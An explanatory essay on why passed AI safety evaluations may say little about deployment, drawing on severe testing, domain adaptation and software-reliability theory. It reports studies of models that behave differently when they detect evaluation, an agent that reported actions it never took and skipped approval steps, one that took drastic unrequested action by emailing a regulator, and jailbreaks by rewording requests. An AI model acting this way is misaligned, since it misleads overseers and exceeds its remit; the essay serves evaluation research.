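# How far passed AI safety tests bear on real use: the gap between evaluation inputs and deployment conditions

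## Severe tests and the conditions they are run under

Before a company releases an AI model, it runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model does harmful or unwanted things. Government institutes and academic groups also run them. Each evaluation covers a limited number of situations, and readers use the result to draw conclusions about other situations, mostly ones that customers will create. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes safety evaluation as this kind of inference. The inference can fail even when the test result is accurate. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warn in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that traditional evaluation results may correlate poorly with a model's behaviour in real use.

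A developer might send a language model 1,000 separate requests for harmful things, such as a recipe for a poison or a letter to defraud a pensioner, and find that it declines them all. The developer then releases the model as an agent, with software that lets it open files, run programs and send email by itself. A company connects the agent to its shared drive and asks it to organize three years of supplier records. Nobody asks for anything harmful during the six hours it works, but it could still delete invoices that an auditor will want, send a confidential price list to the wrong supplier, or open a locked folder with a password it found in an old spreadsheet. The 1,000 refusals are evidence about the model, but they bear on this job only if at least one of the test requests could have revealed such faults.

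### What makes a test severe

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around that thought. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996) sets two conditions for a test result to count as good evidence for a hypothesis. First, the hypothesis must fit the result, which means at the least that the result is not improbable if the hypothesis is true. Second, the test must be severe, meaning that if the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have given a result that fitted it worse, either a failure or a pass with a lower score. The probability of a worse result is the test's severity, and it has to be judged against a specified way the hypothesis could be false, because a claim such as "this agent is safe" can be false in many ways and a test may be good at detecting one of them and useless for detecting another. In *Statistical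 Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo credits the term to Karl Popper, who held that science advances by serious attempts to refute its conjectures, but adds that he never adequately defined it.

Mayo's plainest examples are school exams. Suppose an exam tests whether a student can recite the capitals of all fifty American states. A pass for naming one capital is weak evidence that she can. A pass for saying anything aloud is weaker still, because a student who knows no capitals would also pass. An exam that requires all fifty is as severe as a test can be. Other exams fall between these extremes. Suppose two exams are meant for students who know at least 90% of the material, and one fails 99% of the students who know less, while the other fails only 40% of them. A pass on the first is good evidence that a student knows the material, but 60% of unprepared students would pass the second.

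The probability here is a property of the test procedure, not the probability that the claim is true. It measures how often the claim would do as well as it did if the same procedure were run many times on a system for which the claim is false. A student who passes the say-anything examination may know every capital, and the agent in the supplier's files may behave impeccably, but passing gives no reason to think so. Mayo doesn't expect a number every time. In real experiments the argument is often qualitative and concerns what the procedure would have found if the error had been there.

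Mayo developed this account in opposition to Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for a hypothesis and measures what a person has learned by its probability given the evidence. The disagreement makes little practical difference for weak tests, because in Bayesian statistics a result that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false leaves the claim's probability unchanged. It matters when there are other grounds for belief. A Bayesian can call a poorly tested claim probable because of background knowledge, while Mayo insists that it is still poorly tested. The 2018 book accordingly divides the principle into a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, nobody has evidence for a claim if nothing has been done to rule out the ways it may be false. Under the strong version, surviving a test highly capable of finding a claim's flaws is also evidence for the claim.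 Most criticism of safety evaluations requires only the weak version, but relying on a pass requires the strong one.

Two medical cases in that book closely resemble the problem safety testers face. At Duke University, Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins developed a model to predict which chemotherapy a patient's tumour would respond to, and more than 100 patients signed up for trials that relied on it. Researchers usually check such a model on samples that were not used to build it. A student had objected that the check kept only the samples that fitted the model best and dropped more than half of the original samples. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, properly separated the samples used to build the model from those used to check it, the predictions were no better than chance, whereas the original check would have given good results however poorly the model predicted.

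The other case, which involves no misconduct, is hormone replacement therapy. Many observational studies agreed that it protected women from heart disease, until a large randomised trial found that it raised the risk. In the earlier studies, the women who received the therapy were healthier and better educated than those who did not, so another study of the same design would have repeated the mistake. More data of the same kind does not provide a more severe test for an error that all the data share. Similarly, a developer who follows 1,000 one-message prompts with another 100,000 does little more to test for failures involving the supplier's files.

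In Mayo's account, a test is severe only with respect to a particular claim reached from particular data. She gives the example of a medical scan that almost never misses a disease but often reports one in healthy people. A clean scan is strong evidence of health, but an alarming scan is poor evidence of illness. Similarly, the 1,000 refusals severely test the claim that the model rarely complies with messages of that sort. A model that complied with one in every hundred would refuse all of 1,000 drawn at random only about once in 23,000 attempts. But the refusals hardly test the claim that the agent will leave a stray password alone.

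### What an evaluation consists of

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names the standard parts of an evaluation. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers run several because a model's output varies from run to run. For a simple question, the record of a trial is just the reply, but for an agent it is a *trajectory*, which contains all the messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. A grader, which may be code, another model following written instructions, or a person, then scores the trial. Testers combine the scores into a rate, such as the share of trials in which the model did something forbidden.

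Each part of a test can weaken it. If a flight-booking agent says the flight is booked, the grader has to check the reservation database to confirm it. A grader who read only the last message from the agent in the supplier's files would never learn about the password. A success rate for single trials also doesn't show how reliably an agent succeeds on repeated trials. As Anthropic points out, an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time, and users care whether it succeeds every time. Most safety tests nonetheless rely on the simple rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published sets of safety tests and found that 166 used a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure.

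The oldest and cheapest type of evaluation is the single-turn prompt set, with one message, one reply and one grade, as with the 1,000 refusals. Multi-turn scenarios last several exchanges and use either a script or a second model as the user. In tests of customer-service agents, the second model commonly plays an airline passenger or a shopper. Scenarios can also put the model in situations where behaving well has a downside. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, using an AI grader whose scores were checked against human judges. The paper uses scenarios because a model can answer correctly that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has a downside.

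Simulated agent tasks go further by giving the model tools and a setting to act in. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed models in the role of research assistant inside an AI laboratory and watched for sabotage of safety research. Its report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), found initial evidence against such a tendency in a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The report also includes a caveat about the test's severity, which is more useful than a pass rate alone. It acknowledges that the testers might have missed the tendency if it existed, because a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping notice, or might wait for some other trigger.

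In red-teaming, people or automated systems search for inputs that make the model fail, and change their approach as they learn what works. Red-teaming can also target the assumptions behind a safety plan. In the version that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes, a team tries to disprove one of these assumptions, and its success or failure is evidence about the assumption. Red-teaming is one kind of *stress test*, a test whose inputs are deliberately harder or more provoking than those in ordinary use.

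Developers usually mix these types. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the prompts in pre-release evaluations across the industry are partly machine-generated, partly written by hand and partly taken from real use, and testers pick them for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Published test sets mostly look for faults already described. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 test sets as testing predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and only 33 as searching for new instances of familiar risks. They found that weaknesses in tool use and failures over several steps of reasoning were largely unexplored, and those are the faults most likely to matter to the company with the supplier records. Only 72 of the 210 include an explicit statement of the risks they cover.

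### Three ways for a test to match real use

The *evaluation distribution* is the range of inputs and surroundings in which testers try a model, and how often each occurs. The *deployment distribution* is the range the model meets after release, and how often each occurs there. It is close to what software engineers call an operational profile. In the opening case, the evaluation distribution consists entirely of short, openly harmful requests, while the deployment distribution consists of long clerical jobs with live files.

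Testing and deployment can match in three respects that people often confuse. *Coverage* is whether a test set contains any inputs of each kind found in deployment. *Representativeness* is whether it contains each kind in the proportion found in deployment. *Fidelity* is how closely the tools, users, stored data and consequences in the test behave like the real ones. A test set can have any one of these and lack the others.

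Suppose the agent's customers give it forty kinds of job, and a tester writes 25 questions about each, such as "what would you do if a folder turned out to be locked?" This set has coverage but lacks representativeness, because spreadsheet editing may be half of the real work yet gets one fortieth of the questions. It also lacks fidelity, because the model writes about a locked folder and never encounters one while doing a job. Even the coverage depends on how the tester sorted the jobs. A written question about deleting files covers deletion if the jobs are sorted by subject, but not if they are sorted by what the model does, because the model deletes nothing when it answers.

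A tester who cares about proportions would draw 1,000 requests at random from last month's real ones and have the model answer them with its tools disconnected. The sample is representative, as nearly as 1,000 requests can be, and it has poor fidelity. Its coverage fails at the rare end: a kind of request that turns up once in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample at all. (With an unlimited sample, exact proportions would guarantee coverage. Real samples are never unlimited.)

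A test can have high fidelity but lack the other two properties. Suppose a tester copies a company's whole file system, with working email, the same permissions and staff who answer questions, then has the agent reconcile one month's invoices a thousand times. The test environment closely matches the real one, but the agent has done only one kind of job.

Sample size is separate from all three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* puts it first among the minimum requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test, which needs enough trials to tell a real difference from noise. The test inputs must also represent deployment, and robustness must extend beyond the particular items in the set, so that a pass reflects some lasting property of the model and not practice at passing. Spending more money solves the sample size problem fairly directly, but it does less for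 the other requirements, because a tester can buy a hundred times as many prompts without learning what customers will ask.

### The two claims that a pass supports

People use passed tests to support two kinds of claim. A *rate claim* is that ordinary misbehaviour, such as a rude answer or an invented reference, is rare on average in real use. An *absence claim* is that some serious failure will not occur. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes two corresponding goals as intertwined in current practice. Testers want to see how a model responds under stress, in situations very unlikely to arise in real traffic, and they also want to learn what kinds of misbehaviour will appear and how often.

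A claim about a failure rate needs, above all, test inputs that represent real use, because the average depends on the mixture of requests. Yu and colleagues show how much the mixture can matter. They took the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused harmful requests in a published test set, and multiplied the failure rate for each category by that category's share of queries in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But self-harm made up 0.05% of the real queries and sexual content 5.93%. Their formula therefore gives one failure in about 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 110 for sexual content, a factor of roughly 800. (The paper's table gives a smaller figure for sexual content, which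 does not follow from the numbers beside it.) The calculation corrects only the proportions. It assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts on the same subject, which may be false where the context differs.

Rare kinds of input have little effect on a rate claim. A request that occurs once in 100,000 can add at most one failure in 100,000 to the overall rate, even if the model fails on it every time. For an absence claim, the same request may be the only one that matters, because a service with a million requests a day will receive it about ten times daily. A test of an absence claim doesn't have to match the frequencies of inputs in real use. It has to reach the *failure region*, the set of inputs or situations in which the misbehaviour occurs, and be faithful enough there for the misbehaviour to occur in the test.

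*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that most AI research reports average performance and can tolerate a small share of errors, whereas a safety claim has to rule out those errors. A score of 99.9% is therefore less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Drawing on Popper and Mayo, Navaie treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and points to aviation, where designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. Navaie concedes that the comparison is limited, because aviation has long records of failure rates and well-defined failure modes, and AI safety has neither. The possible inputs to a general-purpose model are also effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish that it will never fail seriously.

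Testing can therefore support only a narrow claim of absence, that a named failure does not occur under named conditions, and a severe test must give that failure a real chance to occur. To support the claim that the agent will not use a stray password, the developer has to leave a password where the agent will come across it, set a job that the agent cannot finish without one, and make the login work.

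## How a gap between test inputs and real use lowers severity

If none of the developer's 1,000 tests contains a stray password, the agent passes all of them whether or not it would use one. The general argument behind that example runs as follows:

1. A pass is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have gone worse had the claim been false.
2. A claim about real use can be false because of failures that occur only in one region of inputs, while the model behaves well everywhere else.
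3. The test set puts little or no weight on that region.
4. So the test would probably have gone just as well if the claim were false in this way, and the pass does little to rule it out.

The argument's first premise is Mayo's severity condition. Anyone who has the test set and has thought of a region can check whether the set neglects it. Most disagreement is about whether failures gather in regions that ordinary tests miss. The argument concludes only that the test is less severe, not that the agent has the fault.

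### What 1,000 tests can detect

Suppose that on one customer job in twenty, the agent reaches a locked folder and the password is in another file. If the agent uses the password in one in ten of those cases, it logs in without permission on one job in 200. The developer's claim that this happens on fewer than one job in 1,000 is then false, but 1,000 tests might not show it.

Write f for the share of tests that fall in the failure region, r for the failure rate inside it and n for the number of tests. A single test lands in the region with probability f and then fails with probability r, so it fails with probability fr and passes with probability 1 − fr. If the tests are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − fr)ⁿ. After a clean pass, any failure at all would have been a worse result, so the severity against this fault is

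severity = 1 − (1 − fr)ⁿ

With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Share of tests in the failure region (f) | Failures to expect in 1,000 tests | Severity | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | about 0.63 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 5 | about 0.99 | 0.5% |

The agent is the same in every row, and so is its failure rate in real use, which depends only on the customers' jobs (5% are in the region, and the agent fails on 10% of those). Only the developer's chance of finding out differs between rows.

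Severity here depends almost entirely on nfr, the expected number of failures, and reaches 95% when nfr is about three. Running more tests can therefore make up for a small f, but not for f = 0. At f = 0.001, the developer would need about 30,000 tests to reach 95%. Fifty tests written to include a stray password would give slightly higher severity than those 30,000.

The r in the formula is the failure rate under test conditions, so tests that poorly match real use lower severity too. If the planted password looks like bait, or the login doesn't work, the agent might use it in only one test in a hundred but use real passwords one time in ten. Severity at f = 0.05 then drops from 0.99 to about 0.39. Accepting some failures also lowers severity. If the tests turn up two failures and the developer accepts that, a worse result means three or more, which has a probability of about 0.88 at f =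 0.05 and only 0.08 at f = 0.01.

The formula treats the tests as independent, which overstates the evidence when many of them come from one template. A model that handles one version of a scenario correctly will probably handle the next version correctly too. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this to 25 tests per template and a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 tests count as about 290 independent ones. Fifty password tests that reuse one spreadsheet and one folder could provide little more evidence than a single test if the agent reacts to all of them alike. Developers rarely publish enough data to make the correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported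 that four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a short proof that better statistics can't make up for inputs the tests never sampled. It compares a safe model with one that misbehaves only in a region of inputs that makes up a share f of the tests and a larger share d of real use. With probability (1 − f)ⁿ, no test falls in the region and both models produce the same test record. Any estimate of deployment risk based on that record must be wrong for at least one of them. For whichever model the estimate fits worse, the average error is at least (dL/4)(1 − f)ⁿ, where L is the difference in expected harm between inputs inside and outside the region. If the unsafe model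 misbehaves in the region only some of the time, (1 − f)ⁿ becomes (1 − cf)ⁿ, where c limits how far the two models' outputs differ there. This is the earlier formula for the chance of a clean pass, with c in place of r. In the password example, a careful agent and the faulty one differ by 0.5 percentage points in real use. With no password tests, the developer can't tell them apart, and no single estimate can be closer than 0.25 points to both.

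Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow but whose owner drives through snow on nearly every trip. If snow appears in one test in 1,000 and always causes a failure, the developer will need 1,000 tests on average to see the first failure, and 2,996 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Srivastava constructs the unsafe models to be as hard to detect as possible and acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave like them.

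### Correcting the mix

A tester who knows what share of real use each kind of task makes up can correct a test average by weighting each kind's failure rate by that share. Yu and colleagues did this with the WildChat queries.

Suppose 50% of customers' jobs are spreadsheet tasks, 30% are email tasks and 20% are shared-folder tasks, while the developer's 1,000 tests comprise 900 spreadsheet tasks, 90 email tasks and 10 shared-folder tasks. The agent fails 9 spreadsheet tasks, 9 email tasks and 2 shared-folder tasks, so its raw failure rate is 2%. Its failure rates for the three kinds of task are 1%, 10% and 20%. Weighting these rates by each kind's share of customers' jobs gives 0.5 + 3 + 4 = 7.5%.

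The corrected figure has the right mix but is much less precise. More than half of it rests on two failures in ten shared-folder tasks, and one more failure there would add two whole percentage points. A result of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allows a calculation of the loss. They show that a reweighted average from n samples is as reliable, in terms of the guarantee they can prove, as a plain average from n/S samples. S is the sum, over all kinds, of the square of the share the tester wants divided by the share the sample has. Here it is

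S = 0.5²/0.9 + 0.3²/0.09 + 0.2²/0.01 = 0.28 + 1 + 4 = 5.28

so the 1,000 tests are worth about 190, which is their *effective sample size*. If the shares matched, S would be 1 and all 1,000 tests would count in full. Shared folders account for 4 of the 5.28, so the loss is cheap to repair. Moving 90 tests from spreadsheets to shared folders brings S down to 1.71 and raises the effective sample size to about 585.

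If the developer had run no shared-folder tests, the last term would require dividing by zero, and no weighting would help. This breaks the condition statisticians call overlap, that every kind of input that occurs in deployment must have some chance of occurring in the tests. The developer would know from the tests that spreadsheets and email contribute 3.5 points to the failure rate, but the untested fifth of the work could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the general point that no number of clean test results puts an upper limit on harm in deployment unless a further assumption links the test and deployment distributions.

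Reweighting also doesn't change the severity of a clean pass. If the agent fails no tests, its observed failure rate is zero under any weighting. But the weights do help show how much failure the tests could have missed. Ten shared-folder tasks without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26% on such tasks, which would add five percentage points to the overall rate.

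Like Yu and colleagues' calculation, this one corrects only the proportions. If the agent's mistakes come from long jobs and all the tests are short, all three failure rates are too low, and so is their weighted average. The developer would have to sort the work by length as well as by subject, and would then find no tests for the long jobs. The developer also needs to know the deployment shares before release, when it has no customers yet.

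### What the theory of domain adaptation adds

Ben-David and colleagues were studying a neighbouring problem, known as domain adaptation. An engineer trains a spam filter on the email of one group of people (the source) and then gives it to someone whose email looks different (the target). They wanted to know how far the filter's error could rise, and proved that

target error ≤ source error + D/2 + λ

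with an additional allowance for estimating D from a limited sample. D measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. To find it, take any two filters of the type under consideration, record how often they disagree with each other on the source and on the target, and look for the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most. D is twice that change. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on source and target added together, that any single filter of that type could achieve.

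The proof uses the best joint filter, h*. The trained filter can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most D/2. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The trained filter's target error is therefore at most its source error, plus D/2, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target.

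In safety testing, the tests are the source, deployment is the target, and the filter is the agent's decision to go ahead with an action or stop. A good test score carries over to deployment if D and λ are both small. The developer can estimate D without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell test inputs from real ones. The better it separates them, the larger D is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reports a clear separation between two public sets of harmful requests and ordinary chat traffic. But D rarely gives a usable number. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones. When they trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on clothing reviews, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. The distance was still useful for ranking training data, since more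 distant data gave more errors. The distance term is likely to be larger for an AI agent, because D grows with the variety of behaviour the theory has to allow for.

The developer cannot estimate λ in the same way. Suppose customers often ask the agent to clear out duplicate files. In the test environment every duplicate is worthless, so deleting is always correct. On the supplier's drive the requests and files look the same, but in one case out of ten the "duplicate" is the signed copy that the auditor wants. No classifier could separate the two sets of inputs, so D is zero. But any fixed rule for the ambiguous cases is wrong in one place or the other, so λ is 0.1, and an agent with a perfect test score makes a mistake on 10% of the real requests. To discover this, someone has to look at real requests and decide the right action for each. Machine-learning researchers call the result labelled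 target data. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of it to estimate λ accurately would not need to rely on the source data. A developer with such records could test the agent on them directly.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a bound with a similar last term and notes that nobody can estimate or control it without target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a small joint error, λ, as a separate requirement from having two close distributions. Researchers often assume λ is tiny and concentrate on the distance, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that training a model to represent the two domains alike can make λ substantial. A developer who makes tests resemble real traffic, judging only by a distance measure, might likewise end up with an unexpectedly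 large λ.

### A limit on finite behavioural tests

As long as f is above zero, more tests raise severity. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines the case where more tests of the same sort cannot help, and calls it normative indistinguishability. In this case, two models have different underlying dispositions but produce exactly the same data in an evaluation.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the evaluation observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions, that models are flexible enough to act differently depending on some signal that goes along with being in a test, and that two possible models behave identically throughout the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. No test confined to those interactions can then tell the two models apart. The proof writes the probability of each tested interaction as a product of terms for the tester's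 procedure and the model's response at each step. These terms are the same for both models, so the test data are equally probable under either. The conclusion follows almost immediately once the reader accepts that such a pair of models exists, so the theorem's relevance depends mainly on how plausible that is.

One of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations simulates an agent crossing a small grid with lava on it. Blue guardrails mark the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in deployment. A robust agent avoids the lava everywhere. A second agent keeps to the safe path when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 runs in the test layouts, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut agent 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

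The other demonstration uses a real language model, the small Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a different label when they didn't. It did so perfectly on new prompts with the original wording. When the same instructions were worded differently, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label.

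The theorem doesn't cover models too simple to take context into account, whose behaviour tests might be able to identify. Ordinary training might also favour simple, uniform behaviour over a hidden switch. Santos-Grueiro responds that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to install a switch, but those examples taught it explicitly. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such a model, but not how often it does so unintentionally. The theorem also assumes that testers see only inputs and outputs. Evidence about a model's internal computations could distinguish two models that act alike, though Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools are good enough to guarantee this. The theorem assigns no probabilities and does not imply that a model that passes its tests is deceptive. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests indispensable for finding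 faults.

The same paper also contains a more encouraging result, a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in deployment can diverge. Let I be the amount of information that a model's observations carry about which setting it is in, measured in nats (the natural-logarithm unit). The probability of any action can then differ between the settings by at most √(2I). If real jobs and test jobs were indistinguishable, I would be zero and the overall mix of actions would be the same in both. But even an I of 0.005, less than a hundredth of a bit, allows a difference of ten percentage points. If one setting has one-message requests and the other has six-hour jobs, length alone is enough to tell the settings apart, and the formula allows any difference.

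### Three objections

Some people think the failure region is less isolated than assumed in the argument. They say an agent that would use a stray password in the fifth hour of a job is probably careless about other people's property in general, and that this carelessness will show in short tests too. If they are right, f is close to 1 and the 1,000 tests are far more severe than the table shows.

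The objection works only if the disposition shows up often enough in short tests. If the carelessness appears in one short test in 10,000, severity over 1,000 tests is again about 0.10, even though any of those tests could have revealed it. There is also evidence that good behaviour does not carry over automatically. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting the request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it. Models' behaviour also changes over long conversations and long tasks. Still, the objection could be right about some faults. A developer could support it by giving several models both short tests and long tasks and checking whether the short scores predict the long ones. Without such a comparison, the claim that the disposition is general remains untested.

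Testing near the failure region is enough only if the tester knows which similarities between inputs matter to the model. Much everyday testing reasonably assumes that similar inputs produce similar behaviour. A developer who has watched the agent sort invoices from 200 suppliers needn't test the 201st. But the grid layouts with and without guardrails have the same lava and the same goal, and the shortcut agent behaves quite differently in them. Two sets of instructions that mean the same to a person had very different effects on the Llama model, although that model was small and Santos-Grueiro had trained it to depend on the wording. The duplicate-files case has the opposite problem, because the inputs match but the right answer changes. The assumption also doesn't help when test and deployment are clearly different, such as a single request and a six-hour job.

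The hardest objection to answer is that this argument would discredit every test. No test covers everything, so a critic can always name an untested condition, such as the agent running on 29 February, and declare the pass worthless.

A test's severity depends on the particular error in question, so a gap in one place doesn't weaken the rest of the evidence. The 1,000 refusals are still strong evidence about openly harmful messages. A rate claim barely depends on 29 February, which is a small share of real use. There is also no reason to expect behaviour to change on that date, but there are reasons to expect a change when a job runs for hours, the tools are unfamiliar or the consequences are real.

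A critic who uses this argument against a particular pass should name the region of inputs, give a reason to think the model may behave differently there, and estimate how much of real use it covers. For an absence claim, the critic can leave out the share, because only the reason matters. The formula doesn't set a standard for how good that reason has to be, so two testers who agree on all the arithmetic may still disagree about which regions are worth testing.

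## Realistic tests and deliberately harsh tests

A developer who can afford 1,000 tests can draw them from ordinary customer jobs or aim them where the agent seems likely to go wrong. Software engineers have argued over this choice since at least the 1980s. Their work shows when a test that looks nothing like ordinary use can be more severe than a realistic one, and what the tester gives up by running it.

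### Testing by frequency of use or by likely faults

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, argued for realistic tests. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) proposed that developers work out how customers will use a system and divide their effort accordingly. An *operational profile* lists all of a system's functions and the probability of each occurring. In later slides, Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a telephone product. Fax calls make up 15% of its operations, so a tester with 1,000 tests would spend 150 on fax calls. If the money runs out early, the most common functions have had the most testing. The share of tests that fail is also a direct estimate of the failure rate customers will see.

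Most testers instead pick inputs that they expect to cause trouble, such as extreme values or heavy loads, and fix whatever breaks. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and Musa's approach operational testing. Supporters of the two approaches had disagreed for years. A development method called Cleanroom dropped debug testing almost entirely, which one critic said led to false confidence, and case studies did not resolve the disagreement.

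Frankl and colleagues compared the approaches mathematically. In their model, testers run T tests and remove the failure region behind each failure they find. The better approach leaves the program failing less often in ordinary use. Suppose there is one failure region, which an ordinary input hits with probability u and a debug test hits with probability h. The fault survives T operational tests with probability (1 − u)ᵀ and T debug tests with probability (1 − h)ᵀ, so debug testing is better whenever h is larger than u.

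Severity is 1 minus the chance that testing misses the fault, so an unrepresentative test is more severe against a particular fault whenever it triggers that fault more often than customer use does. If an agent uses a stray password on one job in 200 (u = 0.005), the developer would need to test 598 ordinary jobs for a 95% chance of catching it. If tests with a planted password catch the fault one time in ten, 29 of them are enough. Even if each planted test cost 20 times as much as an ordinary one, the two approaches would cost about the same.

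Debug testing looks less attractive when a program has several faults. Frankl and colleagues give an example of a program with one large failure region, which 1% of ordinary inputs hit, and five small ones that 0.1% hit each. The program fails 1.5% of the time, and the testers have six tests to bring that down to 1%, which requires finding either the large region or all five small ones. Six operational tests find at least one failure 8.7% of the time and reach the target 5.8% of the time. Suppose debug testers are good enough at finding small faults to have an even chance of finding each one, but have no special skill at finding the large one. They find at least one failure 96.9% of the time but reach the target only 4.1% of the time. Their average result is still slightly better (a remaining failure rate of 1.24%, against 1.44%), and Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat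 contrived. They call the general pattern, in which testers keep finding and fixing faults that users would rarely have met, the "debugger's nightmare".

A red team can also miss faults that appear in ordinary use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a fault in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had learned to use web search as a calculator. The fault appeared in everyday conversations, and a team trying to extract poison recipes would have had no reason to look for it.

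Frankl and colleagues' model weighs a fault only by how often users encounter it, not by the damage it does, which suits a rate claim. But an absence claim may concern a fault so rare that operational tests will almost never reach it, and debug testing is then the only practical way to find it. Frankl and colleagues warn, however, that debug testing can make very reliable software more reliable but can't demonstrate how reliable it has become.

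In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) say that a test set for AI models has to mirror the messy questions of real users and also probe known weaknesses, two goals they describe as being in "genuine tension". They combine questions that people really asked, questions written by experts, and machine-generated questions that fill gaps. A developer who mixes sources like this should report the results for each source separately, because the pooled failure rate describes neither ordinary use nor difficult cases.

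### From harsh conditions to milder ones

Developers often want a harsh test to show more than the absence of one fault. Suppose the developer gives the agent an impossible deadline, has a manager write that jobs depend on the result, and leaves the password in plain sight. If the agent still leaves the password alone, it seems safe to conclude that it will do so on a quiet afternoon with no deadline. That conclusion needs three premises:

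1. Whatever would make the model fail in mild conditions is also at work in the harsh test.
2. Harshness raises the chance that a faulty model fails.
3. A sound model usually passes anyway.

Without the third premise, a pass would be a surprise from any model, sound or faulty, and could not count in favour of soundness.

Engineers rely on a similar argument when they test a hardware component at high stress for weeks to learn how it will wear over years. According to *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007), the accelerated test must produce the same kind of failure as real use, and the stress should stay as close to normal levels as possible, because extreme stress can cause failures that would never occur in service. Components that can fail in several ways are even harder to test this way, because stress may speed up each kind of failure by a different amount.

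A recent experiment on language models gives evidence against each premise. It uses Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls, while another model responds. A judge model then scores the transcript for concerning behaviour. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made these audits more realistic by having a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's moves and choose the version that looked most like real use. They ran 149 scenarios with and without this change on four models. The more realistic audits were less blunt, more gradual and longer. In them, concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

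Opus 4.8 is evidence against the first premise. In long working sessions, it reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps. The original audits were too short to leave much room for this behavior, however much pressure they applied, so passing them is weak evidence that a model lacks faults that appear only in long sessions.

The second premise fails for Sonnet 4.6, which passed the openly provoking audits more easily than the realistic ones. It refused in the original audits, where the harm was stated openly. In the realistic audits, where the same sort of harm was placed inside routine work, introduced gradually or raised only after a friendly relationship had been built up, it often went along, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning.

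GPT-5.5 did badly in the original audits largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had documented evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels. If the claim is that the model stays within its role in ordinary work, GPT-5.5 looks sound but fails the harsh test, contrary to the third premise. Someone who thinks a model should never email a regulator unasked would call the model faulty and the test a good one. The premise can't be judged until the developer says what counts as a fault.

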